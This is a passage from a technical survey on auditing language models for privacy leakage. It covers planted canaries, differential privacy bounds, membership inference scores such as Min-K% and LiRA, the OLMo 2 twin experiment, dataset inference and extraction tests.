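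Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, tested whether authors could plant canaries in their own books. They inserted artificial passages of 25, 50 or 100 tokens into public-domain books, repeating them up to 1,000 times per book. Their partners then trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on three trillion tokens, going through the books twice. Passages repeated 100 times were undetectable. The 100-token passages repeated 1,000 times were detected with an AUC of 0.748. Among these, the AUC was about 0.8 for the more surprising passages and 0.65 for the most predictable.

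Few novelists would repeat the same passage 1,000 times in a book, although a newspaper could spread the copies over its articles. A developer who removes duplicates would also delete most of the copies, so Shilov and colleagues propose planting altered ones, which exact deduplication misses. Filters can also use simpler differences, such as length. *Quantifying Memorization and Privacy Risks in Genomic Language Models* (2026) reports that, apart from length, simple features could not distinguish planted DNA sequences from real ones. The planted sequences had 64 letters and the real ones 256, so a length check would have found them all.

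Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, had a language model write the canaries at high temperature, a setting that makes unlikely words more common. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on Enron emails, using a method that trains only a small number of added parameters. For each canary design, they inserted 3,000 canaries into the training data and held back another 3,000. High-temperature canaries were the easiest to identify as members of the training data, while moderate temperatures worked best when the model had to complete a canary's last ten tokens. Strings of random tokens are more unusual still, but they gave weaker membership signals when repeated fewer than 30 times.

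Mitchell and colleagues then generated 100,000 artificial emails with the fine-tuned model and trained a second model on them. They could still tell from the second model which canaries the first had been trained on, though much less clearly. A company that releases only synthetic data can still leak information about its training records.

Some datasets already contain usable canaries. *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (Rossi, Marek and colleagues, 2026) uses strings such as cryptographic hashes and shortened web addresses. Even after training, an auditor can generate new strings of the same type and rank the real one among them. Since programmers often copy hashes between websites, a good rank may show only that the model saw the hash somewhere, not necessarily in the dataset being audited.

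### When the model can see the secret

Developers who fine-tune a model for chat usually train it to predict the response but not the input before it. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, an OpenAI study from October 2026, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues examined what happens when a secret in the response also appears in the input. One task was rewriting emails that contained a random four-digit code. The code always appeared in the response, while the input showed it, encoded it or replaced it with "[redacted]". In the main tests, the researchers hid the code from the input and ranked it among all 10,000 possibilities, so the maximum exposure was 13.29.

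They repeated the comparison with customer queries to a bank, using OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B. Median exposure stayed below 1.2 even after 64 appearances when the code was visible in the training input, but reached the maximum by 16 appearances when it was hidden. The results were similar for a model that reads screenshots. Its median exposure was 1.39 after 128 appearances with a visible code, but reached the maximum of 14.29 after four appearances with a hidden code.

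The models in the first condition had learned to copy. Given a different code in the input, GPT-OSS-20B reproduced the new one every time. Encoding the code, for example in binary, generally gave results between the two extremes. The test prompt must therefore hide the code. Similarly, a hospital that removes phone numbers from its inputs but leaves them in the responses would be training the model to recall them.

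Schwarzschild and colleagues found that exposure also depends on two things unrelated to the canary's content:

- **Timing.** With a constant learning rate, the size of each training update, canaries that GPT-OSS-20B saw eight times had a median exposure of 3.68 if they came early and 13.29 if they came late. With a rate that shrank during training, the order reversed, from 8.76 for early canaries to 1.32 for late ones.
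- **Other canaries.** Canaries that appeared four times had a median exposure of 3.36 when all canaries appeared four times, but 13.29 when others appeared more often. The frequent ones may have taught the model to recall codes in that format.

These effects don't change the FPR limit, but they mean that a result such as "this model memorizes after four copies" depends on more than the model.

### Hubble

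In *HUBBLE*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) ran a randomized experiment on pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. For each combination of model size (one billion or eight billion parameters) and data size (100 billion or 500 billion tokens), they trained a standard model and one whose data included extra texts. These were book and Wikipedia passages, paraphrases, biographies, chats and questions from standard tests.

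The researchers randomly assigned each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, with fewer levels for the smaller datasets. They first deleted 7,540 training documents that matched the texts, to keep the counts accurate. The insertions made up 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger one. Texts assigned zero copies serve as controls, and the standard models serve as reference models.

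The same number of copies led to less memorization in the larger corpus on nearly all tasks. This may help explain why Meeus and colleagues could not detect 100 copies among three trillion tokens, while 16 were more than enough in a fine-tuning set of about 10,000 examples. Wei and colleagues recommend diluting sensitive data in a larger corpus. This works when a record has a fixed number of copies, but a larger web crawl will also collect more copies of a popular text. The eight-billion-parameter models memorized texts from fewer copies than the smaller models did.

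Six more models were trained with the texts inserted during only part of training. Texts inserted in the first quarter left no measurable memorization in the final model, while those inserted in the last quarter were memorized more than texts spread throughout. Wei and colleagues suggest putting sensitive data early in training. In the OpenAI results, however, a shrinking learning rate reversed the pattern, which is a reason to check the effect of timing for each training recipe.

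**Personal attributes.** The artificial biographies listed nine details, including birthplace, university, email address and a random identifier. Given the rest of a biography, the larger model trained on 100 billion tokens supplied the missing details with nearly 100% accuracy after 16 copies. Given only the name, it did much worse. Accuracy also varied by type of detail, so a test of email addresses can't rule out that a model memorized occupations. Training on paraphrases did not prevent recall, and at high copy counts it made the larger model better at answering from the name alone.

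The chats tested indirect leakage. When given a username, the larger model could not reliably pick that user's personality description from ten options. When given the description instead, it picked the right username 34% of the time after training on 64 copies, compared with 10% for random guessing.

**Test contamination.** For models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single copy of a test question in the training data raised accuracy on that question in three of the benchmarks. Accuracy on questions left out of training mostly did not improve, and it fell on WinoGrande, a test of pronoun resolution. As models trained on more copies of WinoGrande's multiple-choice questions, they also did worse on the same questions in fill-in-the-blank form. The gain came from memorizing particular questions, which an evaluator can detect by comparing accuracy on those questions with accuracy on randomly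 withheld ones.

**Membership inference.** The researchers applied four membership tests to the eight-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens. The table gives the best AUC of the four:

| Inserted text | 1 copy | 4 copies | 16 copies | 64 copies | 256 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages from little-read books | 0.545 | 0.620 | 0.813 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| Artificial biographies | 0.571 | 0.686 | 0.897 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
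| Questions from the MMLU knowledge test | 0.580 | 0.731 | 0.943 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The tests are barely better than guessing for a text that appears once. Detection also depends on the measure used. Wikipedia passages with four copies already had a significantly lower loss in one of the larger models, but verbatim reproduction only began to show a difference at 16 copies.

Wei and colleagues trained three models, each on one kind of text, to check whether the different kinds interfered with each other, and found little effect. The OpenAI study found interference between canaries in the same format, so the two results are consistent.

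### Differential privacy and its audits

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can influence the outcome of training. As Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *How to DP-fy Your Data*, explain, the outcome should be roughly the same with or without one person's data. Formally, let D and D′ be datasets that differ in one record, and let A be the training procedure. For every set O of possible outcomes,

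P(A(D) is in O) ≤ e^ε × P(A(D′) is in O) + δ

ε sets how much influence is permitted, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. To provide this guarantee, developers usually limit how far each training example can move the model's parameters in one step, then add random noise.

The definition limits memorization. In the earlier example, a model trained without the patient's record would produce the patient's phone number with a probability of one in twenty million. With ε = 2, adding the record can raise that probability by a factor of at most e^2, or about 7.4, to about one in 2.7 million. The same factor limits membership tests, so at an FPR of 1%, no test can have a TPR above about 7.4%.

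An auditor can use canaries to calculate a lower bound on the differential privacy parameter ε. Suppose the auditor plants 1,000 canaries once each and holds back another 1,000, and the test flags 200 of the first group and 10 of the second. The true positive rate is 20% and the false positive rate is 1%, so ε must be at least ln(0.20 / 0.01), or about 3.0. Allowing for sampling error in both rates lowers this bound to about 2.3. If the developer claimed ε = 2, there is probably a mistake in the code or the proof. This calculation treats the canaries as independent, which Jagielski notes is an approximation when they share one training run.

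Jagielski also converts exposure into such a bound:

ε ≥ ln(2) × (median exposure − 1)

A median exposure of 5 gives at least 2.8. If the auditor inserted each canary four times, they must divide this bound by four to get 0.7, because the guarantee covers the influence of one record.

A canary audit can refute a privacy claim but can't confirm it, since better canaries might reveal more leakage. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) used computer-optimized images as canaries and in some settings obtained lower bounds on leakage several times higher than earlier methods. The gains were less consistent under the strictest privacy settings.

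*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a one-billion-parameter model that Google pretrained entirely with differential privacy (ε ≤ 2, δ ≤ 1.1 × 10^-10). Google prompted it with the first 50 tokens of about a million training samples and found no exact or near-exact continuations, whereas every earlier Gemma model without differential privacy had produced some. This result is consistent with the privacy guarantee, but the test is a weaker check than a canary audit because a model can memorize text without reproducing it.

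The guarantee covers sequences of 1,024 tokens and counts each copy of a repeated sequence separately. Google's sampling could include a document up to seven times. With seven copies, the permitted factor is e^14, or about 1.2 million, and the limit on the phone number's probability rises to about 6%. The real probability may be far lower, but the guarantee no longer rules out a serious leak. It offers even less protection for a fact that appears in hundreds of documents.

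VaultGemma was also less accurate than Gemma 3 1B, scoring 11.2% against 39.8% on the trivia test TriviaQA. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) reports average factual accuracy on AI topics of 43.2% for VaultGemma and 51.9% for Gemma 3 1B. The two models also differ in their training recipes, so differential privacy may not account for the whole gap.

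### Marker strings in benchmark files

Many benchmark authors put a fixed random identifier in their files and ask developers to exclude any document that contains it. BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks, has one. People often call these identifiers "canary strings", but they are mainly for filtering data, and nobody controls how many copies end up in the training data.

If a model recites a long random identifier without having it in the prompt or looking it up, the identifier was almost certainly in its training data. That doesn't prove that the test questions were there too. Papers, forum posts and software repositories also quote the identifier, so a developer could have removed every benchmark file and still trained on the identifier. A website may also copy the questions without the identifier, in which case a filter that searches for the identifier misses them and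 the model can't learn it from that copy. Evidence of contamination has to come from the questions themselves, for example from comparing the model's results on them with its results on equivalent unpublished questions.

### From canaries to real records

Canaries can overstate the risk to ordinary records. In the Enron experiment, high-temperature canaries gave a stronger signal than real emails planted in the same way. Carlini and colleagues recommend unusual canaries for estimating the worst case and more typical ones for an average case.

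Canaries can also understate the risk. An auditor may plant each canary once when a patient's history is spread over forty similar notes, or put the canaries in the inputs when the history is in the responses that the model learns to produce. Schwarzschild and colleagues therefore say that their results do not establish how large the risk of extracting natural private records is. They expect abstract facts about a person to resemble their codes less than social security numbers do.

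An auditor can narrow this gap by matching the canaries to the real data's formats, repetition and position in training. A hospital could also withhold all the notes of a random sample of patients and compare them with the notes it included. This measures average memorization of real records without repeating anyone's notes, but it can miss a few unusual patients whose records the model memorized. Canaries modelled on those patients are a better test for this.

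## Testing whether a document or a collection was used in training

Canaries only help people who control the data before training. An author, a patient or a regulator usually wants to know whether a developer has already trained on a document or an archive. Membership inference is a way to test this from the model's behaviour. It can work well for a collection but rarely works for a single document that appeared once in the training data.

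### The main scores

The common scores are computed from the probability that the model gives each token of the document. For example, if the tokens of a five-token text have probabilities of 0.5, 0.8, 0.02, 0.4 and 0.1, the natural logarithms average −1.61, so the loss is 1.61. Training lowers the loss on the training data, so the simplest test classifies a document as a member of that data if its loss is low. However, nursery rhymes and legal boilerplate tend to have a low loss whether or not they were in the training data.

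Compression-adjusted loss divides a document's total loss by its size after compression with zlib, a common compression program. Repetitive text tends to have low loss and compress well, so the division partly corrects for how easy a document is to predict. If two documents both have a total loss of 400 but compress to 800 and 400 bytes, they score 0.5 and 1.0, and the first is more likely to have been in the training data.

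Min-K% averages the log probabilities of the least probable K% of tokens. With K at 20, only the token with a probability of 0.02 counts in this example, so the score is its log probability, −3.91. The reasoning is that an unseen text usually contains a few words with very low probabilities, which training on the text would have raised.

Min-K%++ adjusts for how hard each position is to predict. It takes each token's log probability, subtracts the mean log probability under the model's predicted distribution for that position, divides by the standard deviation, and then averages the lowest K% of the resulting scores. Suppose the third token is a surname, where any name would be improbable. If the expected log probability there is −4.5 and the standard deviation is 1.5, the token scores (−3.91 + 4.5) / 1.5, or 0.39. Suppose also that the model gave nearly all the probability at the last position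 to another word, so that the expected value is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.9. The last token then scores −2.0. Min-K%++ therefore picks out the last token instead of the surname that Min-K% picks out.

The reference ratio subtracts a reference model's average log probability for the text from the tested model's. If the tested model's average is −1.61 and the reference model's is −1.82, the ratio is −1.61 − (−1.82), or 0.21 per token. The difficulty of the text affects both models, so it mostly cancels out. A variant, the standardized ratio, divides this difference by its standard error, so that a difference spread evenly over many tokens counts for more than one caused by a few erratic tokens.

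*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) describes the likelihood-ratio attack, or LiRA. The attack trains many reference models on random subsets of similar data, so that some have the item in their training data and others don't. It then fits one bell curve to the item's losses in the first group and another to its losses in the second. The score is the height of the first curve at the tested model's loss, divided by the height of the second curve at that loss. If the two groups have mean losses of 2.0 and 2.3, both with a standard deviation of 0.1, then a loss of 2.1 is about 4.5 times as likely for a model trained with the item. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the same loss would be only 1.06 times as likely, which is almost no evidence.

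In theory, no test has a higher true positive rate at a given false positive rate than one based on the full likelihood ratio. LiRA only approximates that test because it reduces each model to its loss on one item and assumes that the losses are normally distributed. It also requires the tester to train dozens or hundreds of models.

Carlini, Chien and colleagues also showed that loss alone can be a poor test of whether an individual item was in the training data. On an image classifier, the loss test was right 60% of the time on an even mix of training and non-training images. Among the 1% of images with the lowest losses, where it should have been most reliable, it was right only 48% of the time.

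### The OLMo 2 twin experiment

In October 2026, Banaei and colleagues published the most direct measurement so far of what a single exposure to a document leaves in a language model. The Allen Institute for AI (AI2) had trained OLMo 2 1B on four trillion tokens, then on another 50 billion in a final stage called mid-training. The researchers repeated mid-training with one document from each of their 7,814 matched pairs inserted into the data. AI2's random seed fixed the order of the data, so they could replace 0.2% of the chunks and keep everything else the same. AI2's own run serves as a "twin" trained without the inserted documents.

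Each pair contained two documents from the same source, with similar length and difficulty, and a coin flip decided which one to insert. Nearly all the documents were real text. The main results come from 4,832 pairs that were new to the model and in which the inserted document appeared once.

A document's gain is its average log probability per token under the new model minus the same average under the twin. The inserted documents gained 0.0221 more than their partners, which makes each token about 2% more probable. The inserted document gained more in 85.4% of the pairs, and chance can't explain an average difference of this size. But the same data are poor evidence about any single document:

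| Score | Access needed | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | Probability of each token | 0.519 | 1.4% |
| Compression-adjusted loss | Probability of each token | 0.517 | 1.2% |
| Min-K% | Probability of each token | 0.527 | 1.3% |
| Min-K%++ | All probabilities at each position | 0.559 | 1.5% |
| Reference ratio | Also the published model from before mid-training | 0.603 | 1.3% |
| Reference ratio | Also a rerun of mid-training in another data order | 0.745 | 3.7% |
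| Reference ratio | Also the twin | 0.767 | 3.8% |
| Standardized ratio | Also the twin | 0.778 | 8.8% |

The reference ratio misses more than 96% of members at a 1% FPR, even with the twin, which no real claimant would have. At a 0.1% FPR it identifies 0.19% of them, close to the 0.1% expected from guessing. Detection is poor because the difference in gain within a pair has a standard deviation of 0.0309, which is larger than its mean. Inserting a document raises nearly all scores a little and leaves no separate group of high-scoring documents for a threshold to pick out.

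Documents that were in neither run also changed, and by different amounts in different domains:

| Document type | Average gain without insertion | Extra gain from insertion | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR, separate threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange posts | 0.007 | 0.025 | 0.962 | 52.0% |
| Wikipedia pages missing from the training snapshot | 0.011 (all Wikipedia) | 0.018 | 0.900 | 12.7% |
| Wikipedia pages created after the cutoff | 0.011 (all Wikipedia) | 0.018 | 0.874 | 8.5% |
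| arXiv papers | 0.042 | 0.023 | 0.718 | 5.5% |

An average inserted StackExchange post gained about 0.032, less than an average arXiv paper that the model never trained on. A single threshold high enough to avoid flagging unseen arXiv papers therefore misses most inserted StackExchange posts. With a separate threshold for each document type, the overall TPR rises from 3.8% to 16.5%, or to 31.4% with the standardized ratio. These rates are less stable because only a few controls determine each threshold.

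Insertion had a similar average effect on all four document types. StackExchange posts are short and often formulaic, so their gains vary less from post to post, which makes them easier to identify. Gains on arXiv papers vary more, perhaps partly because 90% of the inserted tokens were from arXiv papers, which shifted the gains on related papers unevenly.

Scoring more of a document makes it easier to tell whether it was used in training, but only up to a point. For long arXiv papers, the AUC was 0.587 using the first 16 tokens and 0.726 using the first 4,096, but scoring the rest of the paper added only 0.003. Averaging over more tokens removes the noise between tokens, but most of the remaining variation is between documents.

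### Repetition, forgetting and post-training

Repeated documents are much easier to identify. For arXiv papers, the effect grew almost in proportion to the number of copies, from 0.023 for one copy to 0.159 for eight and 0.726 for 32. At a 1% false positive rate, the true positive rate rose from 6% for one copy to 14% for two, 41% for four and 79% for eight. These percentages are rough because, with about 100 pairs at each level, the threshold depends on one or two controls. A test on a single document may therefore be able to identify a widely reprinted news story but not an obscure blog post.

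Testing only the final model doesn't show how much it has forgotten. Banaei and colleagues found that documents inserted early in training left about as strong a trace in the final model as those inserted late. They also scored the documents on 24 checkpoints saved during training. Documents inserted in the first 4,000 updates had an average effect of 0.084 soon afterwards, of which at most 21% remained at the end. Those inserted after update 20,000 had an initial effect of only 0.022, of which up to 82% remained. Both groups ended at about 0.018. The learning rate fell steadily to zero, so early documents changed the model more, but their effects had more time to fade. These two differences need not cancel out under another learning-rate schedule, which may be why early and late canaries gave such different results in other experiments.

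Chat models are trained further before release, so the researchers put both models through AI2's full recipe, which fine-tunes on example responses, then on human or machine preferences, and finally uses reinforcement learning. The average effect was still 89% of its earlier size, but the AUC fell from 0.767 to 0.697. The strongest traces came from partly different documents than before, and the correlation between a pair's effect before and after the further training was only 0.32. StackExchange posts lost most of their advantage, as their AUC fell from 0.962 to 0.745.

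### Scores without a reference model

Outsiders rarely have a good reference model. None of the scores that use the tested model alone identified more than 1.6% of OLMo 2's members at a 1% false positive rate.

*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found the same result with a different design. Developers shuffle their data before training, so the data used before a given checkpoint has the same distribution as the data used after it. A tester who has the checkpoint and the data order can use the earlier data as members and the later data as non-members. On five Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, six attacks had AUCs between 0.487 and 0.513, no better than blind classifiers. The standard error was about 0.013, so this test could easily have missed an AUC of 0.519, which is what loss achieved in the twin experiment.

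Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) are somewhat more optimistic in *OLMo-Detect*. They matched members and non-members from nine kinds of OLMo 2 training data on vocabulary and, where possible, on date and quality. Blind classifiers did no better than guessing. Compression-adjusted loss was the best of 15 attacks that need no labelled examples, with an average AUC of 0.68 across four model sizes.

Problems from purpose-built mathematics datasets account for much of this average. For the eight most effective attacks, the mean AUC was 0.86 on these problems and 0.59 on everything else. The subject alone doesn't explain the difference, since web pages about mathematics were no easier to identify than other text. Repetition doesn't fully explain it either, since one of the mathematics datasets averaged only 1.25 copies per member.

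The filtering may also have raised the scores. Shi and colleagues discarded non-members that shared too many 13-token sequences with the training data. They couldn't apply this filter to members, which are in that data. Wang and colleagues object to a similar step in MIMIR, an older benchmark, because filtering only the non-members for overlap gives the two groups different distributions. A blind classifier that only counts words might miss some of these differences. In the twin experiment, the search for overlaps covered both documents in each pair, so it couldn't bias the comparison either way.

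The two studies also rank the two scores differently. Min-K% does better than Min-K%++ in *OLMo-Detect* (0.66 to 0.56) but worse in the twin experiment (0.527 to 0.559). Banaei and colleagues point out that Shi and colleagues did not match on difficulty. The ranking seems to depend on the controls, so a vendor's claim to use the best score means little without them.

Poor matching can also hide membership. When Shi and colleagues replaced the matched members with randomly chosen ones, the AUC on mathematical web pages rose by 0.29 for plain loss but fell by 0.31 for compression-adjusted loss. A developer therefore cannot use a near-chance AUC from badly matched data to show that the model leaks nothing.

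### Three attacks from 2026

Several papers from 2026 report much higher scores, so it is worth checking their controls.

*Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild* (Yi and Li, 2026) presents SimMIA, which needs only generated text, so it works on commercial models. SimMIA samples the next word many times after each prefix of a document and measures how close the samples are in meaning to the real word. It repeats this with text known not to be in the training data placed before the document, and compares the results. The reported AUC is 0.867 for Claude 4.5 Haiku, and a variant that counts only exact matches reaches 0.902 for GPT-5-Chat.

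However, the members describe events from 2015 and 2016, while the non-members describe events from March to September 2025. Any model will predict text about older, widely reported events better, even if it never trained on that particular page. SimMIA's last step comes from an earlier attack called ReCaLL, so ReCaLL's results are a useful check. ReCaLL has an AUC of 0.961 for Pythia 6.9B on Yi and Li's benchmark, but it never exceeded 0.498 for the smaller Pythia models on the shuffled data of Wang and colleagues. SimMIA may detect some membership, but these figures don't show that it does.

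The second attack, memTrace, uses a model's internal activity as well as its output. *Neural Breadcrumbs* (Makhija, Arivazhagan and colleagues, 2026) computes 2,085 features for Pythia 1B from each text's hidden states and attention patterns, then trains a classifier on texts labelled as members or non-members of the training data. The average AUC is 0.85. But hidden states also encode a text's topic, style and format, so the classifier could learn any such difference between the two groups. The main comparison includes nine other attacks but no text-only classifier.

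The study's LLaMA 7B results serve as a placebo test. The labels for the Wikipedia, PubMed Central and Hacker News texts follow The Pile's split into training and held-out data, but Meta trained LLaMA 7B on its own mixture and did not follow that split. A test that detects membership should therefore score about 0.5 for LLaMA on these texts. memTrace scores 0.90, 0.80 and 0.85, so it is probably separating the texts by something other than membership.

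The third attack has much better controls, because its non-members are held-out texts from the same source as the fine-tuning data. In *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) slide short windows along a text and count how often the fine-tuned model has a lower loss than the original. This method, WBC, limits the influence of the few tokens whose loss changes most. Those tokens are mostly common terms in the subject area, and their loss falls for members and non-members alike. Over 11 datasets, WBC had an average AUC of 0.839, compared with 0.754 for the best earlier method, and a TPR of 14.6% at a 1% FPR, compared with 5.2%.

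This result is credible for fine-tuning, but it doesn't apply to pretraining. In the analysis that motivated the method, the model was trained on 10,000 texts, three times each, and the original model was available as a reference. A company that fine-tunes an open model on patient letters is in roughly this situation, unlike a novelist with a complaint about a commercial chatbot.

### Many reference models

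Some researchers have blamed the weak results on methods that use little compute. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues tested this in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025) by pretraining more than 4,000 models of 10 million to a billion parameters on web text. They ran each LiRA attack with 128 reference models, each trained on a random half of a common pool. Random assignment also makes members and non-members comparable.

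Under typical conditions, with one pass over an amount of data suited to the model's size, the AUC never reached 0.7, with 0.699 for a model with 85 million parameters and 0.553 for the largest. Adding reference models soon made little difference. Going from 128 to 256 improved the AUC by only 0.2%. More passes over the data had a larger effect. A model with 44 million parameters had an AUC of 0.620 after one pass over its whole dataset and 0.744 after two passes over half of it.

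Predictions for individual texts were also unstable. The estimated chance of correctly identifying a given member had an average standard deviation of 0.143 across training runs with different random seeds. For many texts the average chance was close to one half, so a different data order could reverse the prediction, and an auditor who tests one released model sees only one of these outcomes.

The twin experiment supports the same conclusion, although it used a single reference that was an unusually close match. The studies suggest that single documents give a weak signal mostly because of how large-scale training works, and that better statistics will bring limited gains. Neither study tested a model with more than about a billion parameters, and larger models may memorize more.

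### Why most flagged documents can be non-members

Even at a low FPR, most flagged documents are false alarms when members are rare. Suppose an auditor screens 100,000 documents, of which 200 (0.2%) are members. At an FPR of 1%, the reference ratio with the twin has a TPR of 3.8%, so it flags about eight members and 998 non-members. Its precision is therefore about 0.8%.

Precision rises to 17% at a prevalence of 5%, and to 79% at 50%. A paper that evaluates its attack on equal numbers of members and non-members reports results for a prevalence of 50%, which may differ from the prevalence in the auditor's own case.

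Raising the threshold doesn't necessarily help. At a 0.1% FPR, the reference ratio's TPR is 0.19%, and its precision at 0.2% prevalence falls to about 0.4%. At the same FPR, the standardized ratio has a TPR of 2.94%, but its precision is still only about 6%. With eight copies of a document, precision at a 1% FPR rises to roughly 13%.

Using 128 reference models doesn't solve the problem either. LiRA ranked texts by how likely they were to be members for one of Hayes and colleagues' models, and 713 of the top 1,000 were members, in a pool that was half members. If only 0.2% of the pool were members, about 0.5% of the texts above the same cutoff would be members.

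Prevalence here reflects everything the auditor knew before the test. A claimant whose server logs show that the developer's crawler downloaded the page starts from a much higher prevalence than one who picked a page at random. Those logs will usually be stronger evidence than the test score.

### From one document to a collection

A collection is easier to test than a single document because the effect of training has the same direction in most documents, while much of the noise cancels out when averaged. In the twin experiment, the difference within one pair averaged 0.0221 with a standard deviation of 0.0309. Averaging 13 pairs leaves the expected difference at 0.0221 but reduces the standard deviation to 0.0309 / √13, or 0.0086. The expected difference is then about 2.6 standard deviations above zero, compared with 0.7 for a single pair.

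A one-sided test with a 5% false positive rate requires a result about 1.6 standard deviations above zero. Thirteen pairs reach that threshold about 80% of the time, which Banaei and colleagues confirmed by repeatedly drawing 13 pairs from their data. With the standardized ratio, only seven pairs are needed.

A 5% FPR is lenient for a serious accusation, since one in 20 innocent developers would fail the test. By the same calculation, an FPR of one in 10,000 would require just over 40 pairs, which is still a small number for a newspaper or a hospital. The signal is weaker after post-training, so a 5% FPR then requires about 21 pairs instead of 13.

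These figures assume that each suspected document has a partner that is equally predictable and certainly unseen, and that the reference model is close to the tested one. Using a rerun of the training in a different data order as the reference raises the requirement only to 14 pairs, but using the published model from before mid-training raises it to 87. The claimant also has to choose the documents before looking at any scores. If the developer used only half of the collection, the average effect halves, so the test needs about four times as many pairs.

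### Dataset inference and its critics

Dataset inference methods test whether a developer trained on a collection. The claimant scores documents from the suspected collection and documents held back from it, then tests whether the average scores differ. A publisher might compare its published articles with articles it never released. A method that Maini and colleagues proposed in 2024 assumes that both groups come from the same distribution.

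The main criticism is that this assumption often fails, and that more data can make the resulting error worse. Suppose published articles score 0.01 higher on average than the unpublished articles they are paired with because editors have polished them, the differences within pairs have a standard deviation of 0.03, and the developer trained on neither group. With 13 pairs, the average difference is 1.2 standard errors from zero, and the test will usually find nothing. With 500 pairs, it is about 7.5 standard errors from zero, and the test will report a p-value below one in a trillion, which shows only that the two groups differ.

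The same error can occur without any difference in style. If the developer trained on many papers from a field, the field's other papers will also score higher. For this reason, a test comparing 13 unseen arXiv papers with StackExchange posts wrongly identified the papers as training data almost every time. Some methods replace the held-back documents with machine-written ones, but a claimant then has to show that human and synthetic text are equally predictable to a language model.

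A collection whose order is arbitrary can be tested without held-back documents. Makhija and colleagues describe a method by Oren and colleagues for detecting whether a developer trained on a benchmark. A model trained on the benchmark file may give the questions a higher probability in their published order than in a shuffled one. If the order carries no meaning, every order is equally likely to score highest for a model that never trained on the file. Flagging a model only when the published order beats 99 random shuffles therefore gives an FPR of 1%, as in the rank test for canaries. The method fails if the questions go from easy to hard, or if the developer shuffled them before training. It would suit a table of patient records in random order better than a novel.

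Dataset inference is most reliable with a randomized holdout, such as the notes of a random sample of patients, because any difference in style between the held-out notes and the rest is then due to chance. A hospital using such a holdout has to count patients rather than notes when it calculates the error rate.

### What a positive result says about memorization

If the controls are sound, a positive result is evidence of memorization, though the amount memorized may be very small. The average effect in the twin experiment makes a typical 50-token passage about three times as probable. A passage that the model would otherwise have produced once in 10^30 attempts would still appear only about three times in 10^30.

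Hayes and colleagues tested whether they could extract the 713 training-set members that LiRA had correctly placed among its top 1,000. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each text and computed the probability that it would generate the next 50. For the most extractable text, this probability was about one in 100,000, so an attacker would need about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of extracting it. They found no correlation between how easy a text was to identify as a member and how easy it was to extract.

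A positive result for a whole document also doesn't show which part the model memorized. The evidence may come from a doctor's habitual phrasing, even if the model memorized nothing about the patient's diagnosis. For a collection, the result is an average, which would look the same whether every document contributed weak evidence or a tenth of them contributed strong evidence. It therefore can't support a claim about any particular document.

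A positive result also doesn't identify the developer's source. A newspaper's article may have reached the training data through a licensed archive or a reader's forum post. The source is even harder to identify when a test measures whether the model knows a document's facts. *Pop Quiz Attack* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses four questions about each record, each with four answer options, and classifies the record as part of the training data if the model gets at least two right. The average AUC was 0.873 for models fine-tuned on half of each dataset. But a model that guesses at random will get two or more right 26% of the time, and one that learned the facts from another website will do so more often.

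A negative result can mean that the document was never in the training data, that its trace faded during later training, or that the test was too weak to detect it. Even the twin missed most members, so a developer can't use a low score on one document as proof that the document wasn't used in training.

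## Testing whether text can be extracted from a model

An extraction test checks whether a model will reproduce a passage. Unlike a membership test, it produces text that a patient, an author or a judge can compare with the original. The auditor still has to show that the text is too unpredictable for the model to have produced without memorizing it, and that someone could obtain it in a realistic number of attempts.

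### The standard test and its variants

The standard test, called discoverable extraction, uses 100 consecutive tokens from a training document. Researchers give the model the first 50 tokens (the prefix), about 37 English words, and let it generate 50 more with greedy decoding. They count the passage as extracted if the output exactly matches the document's next 50 tokens (the suffix).

Greedy decoding gives only a yes-or-no result, which can mislead in both directions. Suppose a model gives 49 of the suffix's 50 tokens a probability of 99% each, but gives the remaining one 45% and a wrong token 50%. Greedy decoding picks the wrong token, so the passage fails the test, although random sampling would produce the suffix in about 27% of attempts. In another passage, every correct token might rank first with a probability of only 40%. Greedy decoding would reproduce that suffix, but random sampling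 would produce it only about once in 10^20 attempts.

Probabilistic extraction measures how likely the model is to produce the real suffix when given the prefix. Computing this takes one pass through the model and no sampling, but it requires token probabilities, which users of commercial chatbots usually can't get. Studies often assume that the software samples only from the 40 most probable tokens at each step, so any suffix containing a token outside those 40 scores zero.

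Near-verbatim extraction also counts versions that differ slightly from the original, such as by up to five inserted, deleted or replaced tokens. A model that writes "grey" for "gray" throughout a passage has still reproduced it. The score should be the total probability of all such versions, but there are too many to add up. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, replacing five tokens in a 50-token passage alone allows about 2 × 10^31 versions. Researchers therefore search for the most probable versions and add up their probabilities, which gives a lower bound on the total.

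### Why a match is not enough

All of these tests can give a high score to text that the model never memorized. The simplest example is the "repeat after me" prompt. Cooper and colleagues used it to get OLMo 2 32B Instruct to reproduce 70.1% of the training passages and 70.6% of the non-training passages. An auditor who tried only training passages could have reported a 70% extraction rate.

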